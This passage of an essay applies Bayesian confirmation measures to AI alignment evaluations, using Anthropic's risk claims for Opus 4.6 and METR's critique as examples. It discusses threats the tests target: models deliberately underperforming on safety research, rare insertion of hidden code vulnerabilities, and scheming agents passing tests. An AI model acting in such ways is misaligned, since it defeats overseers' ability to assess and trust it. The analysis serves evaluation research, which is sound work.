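The familiar model's test is better at catching misaligned models, but the new model had more room to improve. The weak law of likelihood doesn't settle the comparison, because it compares two hypotheses given a single piece of evidence, and here each model's pass is a separate piece of evidence.

The same difficulty can arise with two hypotheses about one system. Anthropic rates how much Opus 4.6's apparent lack of harmful tendencies protects against each of eight routes to catastrophe. It calls this protection "strong" against widespread deliberate underperformance on safety research, but only "moderate" against hidden vulnerabilities in code. Anthropic reasons that tests are more likely to expose the underperformance because it would require frequent misbehavior, while the code vulnerabilities would require only rare misbehavior.

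That is a good point about b. A model that misbehaved on 5% of tasks would pass all 100 independent tests only 0.6% of the time, while one that misbehaved on 0.1% of tasks would pass them all 90% of the time. If aligned models always pass, the likelihood ratios are about 170 and 1.1. If both dangers were equally probable beforehand, d, r, l, Z and F would all rank the evidence against the frequent danger above the evidence against the rare one. But if the frequent danger was already very improbable, ruling it out would provide almost no confirmation on d or r. Anthropic's labels make most sense as statements about how well the tests can detect each danger.

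**A pass is strong evidence of alignment.** This claim needs a measure and a cut-off. The illustrative figures for Opus 4.6 are a 90% prior for alignment and a b of 5%. With these figures, a pass raises the probability of alignment to 99.4%. The likelihood ratio is 20, which just counts as "strong" on Kass and Raftery's scale, and Z is 0.94. But d is 0.09 and r is 1.1, far below their illustrative cut-offs of 0.2 and 2.

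No test could reach those two cut-offs from a prior of 90%. So the better Anthropic's argument for Claim 1 is, the lower the scores its tests can reach on d and r. METR doubts whether the evidence strongly supports Claim 3, and "strongly" needs a scale here too. But METR gives specific reasons why the tests might miss things, and those reasons would matter on any measure.

Claims that something is weak evidence are more likely to survive a change of measure, provided that "weak" means a likelihood ratio close to 1. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* makes such a claim about a different part of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), on the risks of automating AI research. It objects that a staff survey provided "little evidence" about the overall risk, partly because of the small sample and the framing of the questions.

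If a reassuring result is only 1.05 times as likely when the risk is low as when it is high, then for any reader r can't exceed 1.05, the measures z, n, m and c can't reach 0.05, and d can't exceed about 0.012. However, s can still be high. If aligned systems always pass a test and misaligned ones pass 99% of the time, a pass raises a 50% probability of alignment only to 50.3%, but s is 0.50 because a failure would have lowered that probability to zero. A low score on d or r also doesn't establish that the result is weak evidence, since the reader may already have been confident.

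### What a decision needs, and what other readers need

Someone deciding whether to release a system can ignore all nine measures and use only the posterior and the stakes. Suppose releasing an aligned system would earn $100 million and releasing a misaligned one would cost $10 billion. Release then has a positive expected value only if the probability of alignment is above 99.01%. For someone who starts at 90%, a pass raises the probability to 99.4% if b is 5%, which is enough, but only to 94.7% if b is 50%, which isn't.

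Writers on safety assessment often have the posterior in mind. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* describes the goal of an automated alignment program as an "overall safety assessment", an estimate of the probability that the next AI agent is not scheming. In *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) use measures such as l to check that evidence discriminates between a claim and its negation, then use only the posterior to calculate confidence in the rest of the argument.

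A high prior probability of safety can make a passed test unnecessary for release. The Redwood Research post says current assessments "aren't critical" because models at the level of Mythos seem unlikely to cause a catastrophe "on priors". In the example, someone who was 99.5% sure of alignment would release the system without testing it. A test could still be worth running, but only because a failure might stop the release.

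This reply works for a single decision-maker, but other readers may have different priors. A regulator who starts at 50% and accepts the company's b of 5% will be only 95.2% sure after the pass, which is below the threshold. The regulator can multiply their own odds by the likelihood ratio of 20, but can't use the company's figure of 99.4% because they can't tell how much of it came from the test. If the company publishes both its prior and its posterior, readers can work out the ratio by dividing the final odds of 180 to 1 by the initial odds of 9 to 1.

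Publishing a and b separately is better still, because readers can't work out from the ratio alone how much a failure would have counted against alignment. With a ratio of 20, a failure would have refuted alignment if the pass rates were 100% and 5%, but would have divided the odds of alignment by only 2.4 if they were 60% and 3%.

Many safety engineers distrust such numbers. Barrett and colleagues cite interviews with 19 practitioners, of whom 13 had negative views of quantitative methods for assessing confidence and only one had a positive view. Bloomfield and Rushby stopped recommending, for general use, the formulas that Barrett and colleagues had used to combine probabilities, because the formulas gave very low confidence in almost any large argument. But a company could publish a wide range for b without claiming precision. Anthropic's three claims already separate the prior, the pass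 and the chance that a misaligned model would pass, which is why METR could accept the first two and question the third. If Anthropic replaced "very unlikely" with a range and stated which kinds of misalignment it covers, readers with any prior could do the same.
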